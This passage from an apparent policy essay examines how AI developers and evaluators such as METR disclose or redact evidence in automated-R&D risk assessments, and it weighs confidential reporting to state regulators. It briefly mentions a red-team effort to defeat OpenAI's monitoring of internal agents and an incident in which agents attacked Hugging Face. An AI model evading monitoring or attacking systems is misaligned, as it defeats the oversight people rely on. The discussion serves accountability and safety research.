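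| Matters withheld | The kind of evidence, the reason, who has seen it, and whether the conclusion depends on it | Internal research data; METR has seen some of it |

Readers would have learned from the first three fields that Anthropic was close to its threshold and might have passed it. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the August report understated the acceleration overall. Brinsa writes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

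The evidence field would have exposed a weakness in Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how much AI helped with research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a private supplement in which Anthropic gave METR the list of questions. The questions would probably not help a competitor or a terrorist, so Anthropic might have published them if it had needed to give a reason for withholding them.

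A template cannot make a poor estimate accurate, as Lehman's ratio illustrates. Developers could also learn to fill in the boxes with as little information as possible, but readers would notice an empty box more easily than an omission from a 186-page report.

### The redactions in METR's November assessment

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the clearest case of conclusions being published without most of their evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

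METR published a table of the information it had seen but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the table includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged the removals made METR's work harder to check.

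METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." For example, it estimated from benchmarks that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but by only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The estimates might differ because Anthropic's earlier results understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Outsiders cannot use METR's internal evidence to choose between these explanations.

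METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This may matter more than the current pace, because it affects how soon AI could do most of the research. But readers cannot check the finding, since Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

Even a complete list of redactions would not have shown that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. A disclosure rule should therefore cover cancelled investigations too. METR told readers about this one, but it also warned that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which may make an evaluator hesitate to object.

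### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra made the general argument in September, before METR's assessment appeared. She thinks outside investigators should develop their own hypotheses about loss of control, look for evidence, and publish as much of it as they can, instead of only checking companies' vague claims. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

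Cotra expects publishing risk assessments to help developers learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's work mainly from public documents. She often talks to company researchers who read other developers' reports for ideas about alignment training and monitoring, but the reports rarely have enough detail for them to reproduce a method.

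Publication would also bring in scientists who stand to gain much less than company employees from faster progress but could die in a catastrophe like anyone else. Cotra expects standards written with their help to put more weight on safety. These scientists could also judge the evaluators' work.

Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra says a careful reader can now interpret the findings about as well as she can. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, but it was still useful because Cotra could conclude from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Readers can form an independent opinion from a partial account, but that opinion might change if the rest became public.

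### Misuse and trade secrets

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. The exact questions that a model answered well in a weapons test could help someone misuse the model. Publishing them would also spoil the test, because later models might learn the answers in training. For biology tests, a developer can publish the type of test, the number of experts and the spread of their scores, and show the questions only to cleared reviewers.

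Flaws in monitoring are dangerous mainly until the developer fixes them. In October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, covering the system as it stood in July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. Software security researchers often delay publication too, so that flaws can be fixed first.

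Trade secrets are harder to handle because a delay long enough to protect them may also make the evidence useless. A year-old account of how Anthropic sped up its research might no longer help its competitors, but by then the models it described could have helped build several successors. Anthropic's concern about accelerating others is also a valid safety argument, because publishing details that helped four competitors move faster could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure.

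The argument for secrecy applies better to methods than to results. The estimate "slightly below two, possibly above" reveals almost nothing about how to speed up research, yet Anthropic included it only in the private version of its August report. Developers should have to publish their estimates, ranges and reasons for doubt in nearly every case. They have a stronger case for withholding the details of algorithms, but someone else should decide whether a particular detail qualifies.

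### Confidential reports to supervisors

Banks also keep some information confidential, and their supervisors see much more than Pillar 3 disclosures reveal. An AI regulator could likewise receive the full assessment while the public gets a redacted one. An official with both versions can tell whether the redactions protect the public or the company's reputation. New York's RAISE bill took this approach in 2025. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, developers would have published a redacted safety plan, and the attorney general could have seen the full one. The legislature has since rewritten the bill.

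The incident reports that AI companies file with New York will stay confidential because the public records law will not apply to them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Confidentiality may lead companies to report more candidly, but it keeps researchers from learning from the incidents.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He is particularly concerned about internal AI models, such as the unreleased research model behind most of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack. The public could not have learned about such a model from product launches.

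The proposal looks practical. Officials in New York and California will deal with similar reports because New York's law closely follows California's (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). California and Illinois will receive incident reports under their own laws, so states without such laws would gain the most. Several states could also share the few experts able to interpret the reports. But each new recipient adds a place from which someone could steal or leak the reports.

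Sharing risk assessments among officials does not replace publishing them. German bank supervisors had confidential information and still approved models that understated risk, and many AI regulators will have less experience than those supervisors had. A confidential report also has fewer readers who might catch a mistake, such as a total smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version of METR's November assessment. Lawmakers would see the evidence, but outside scientists would see it only if Congress released it.

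Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. If a future federal standard covered incident reports, developers might send them to the federal government instead of the states, which would then need an agreement to see them.
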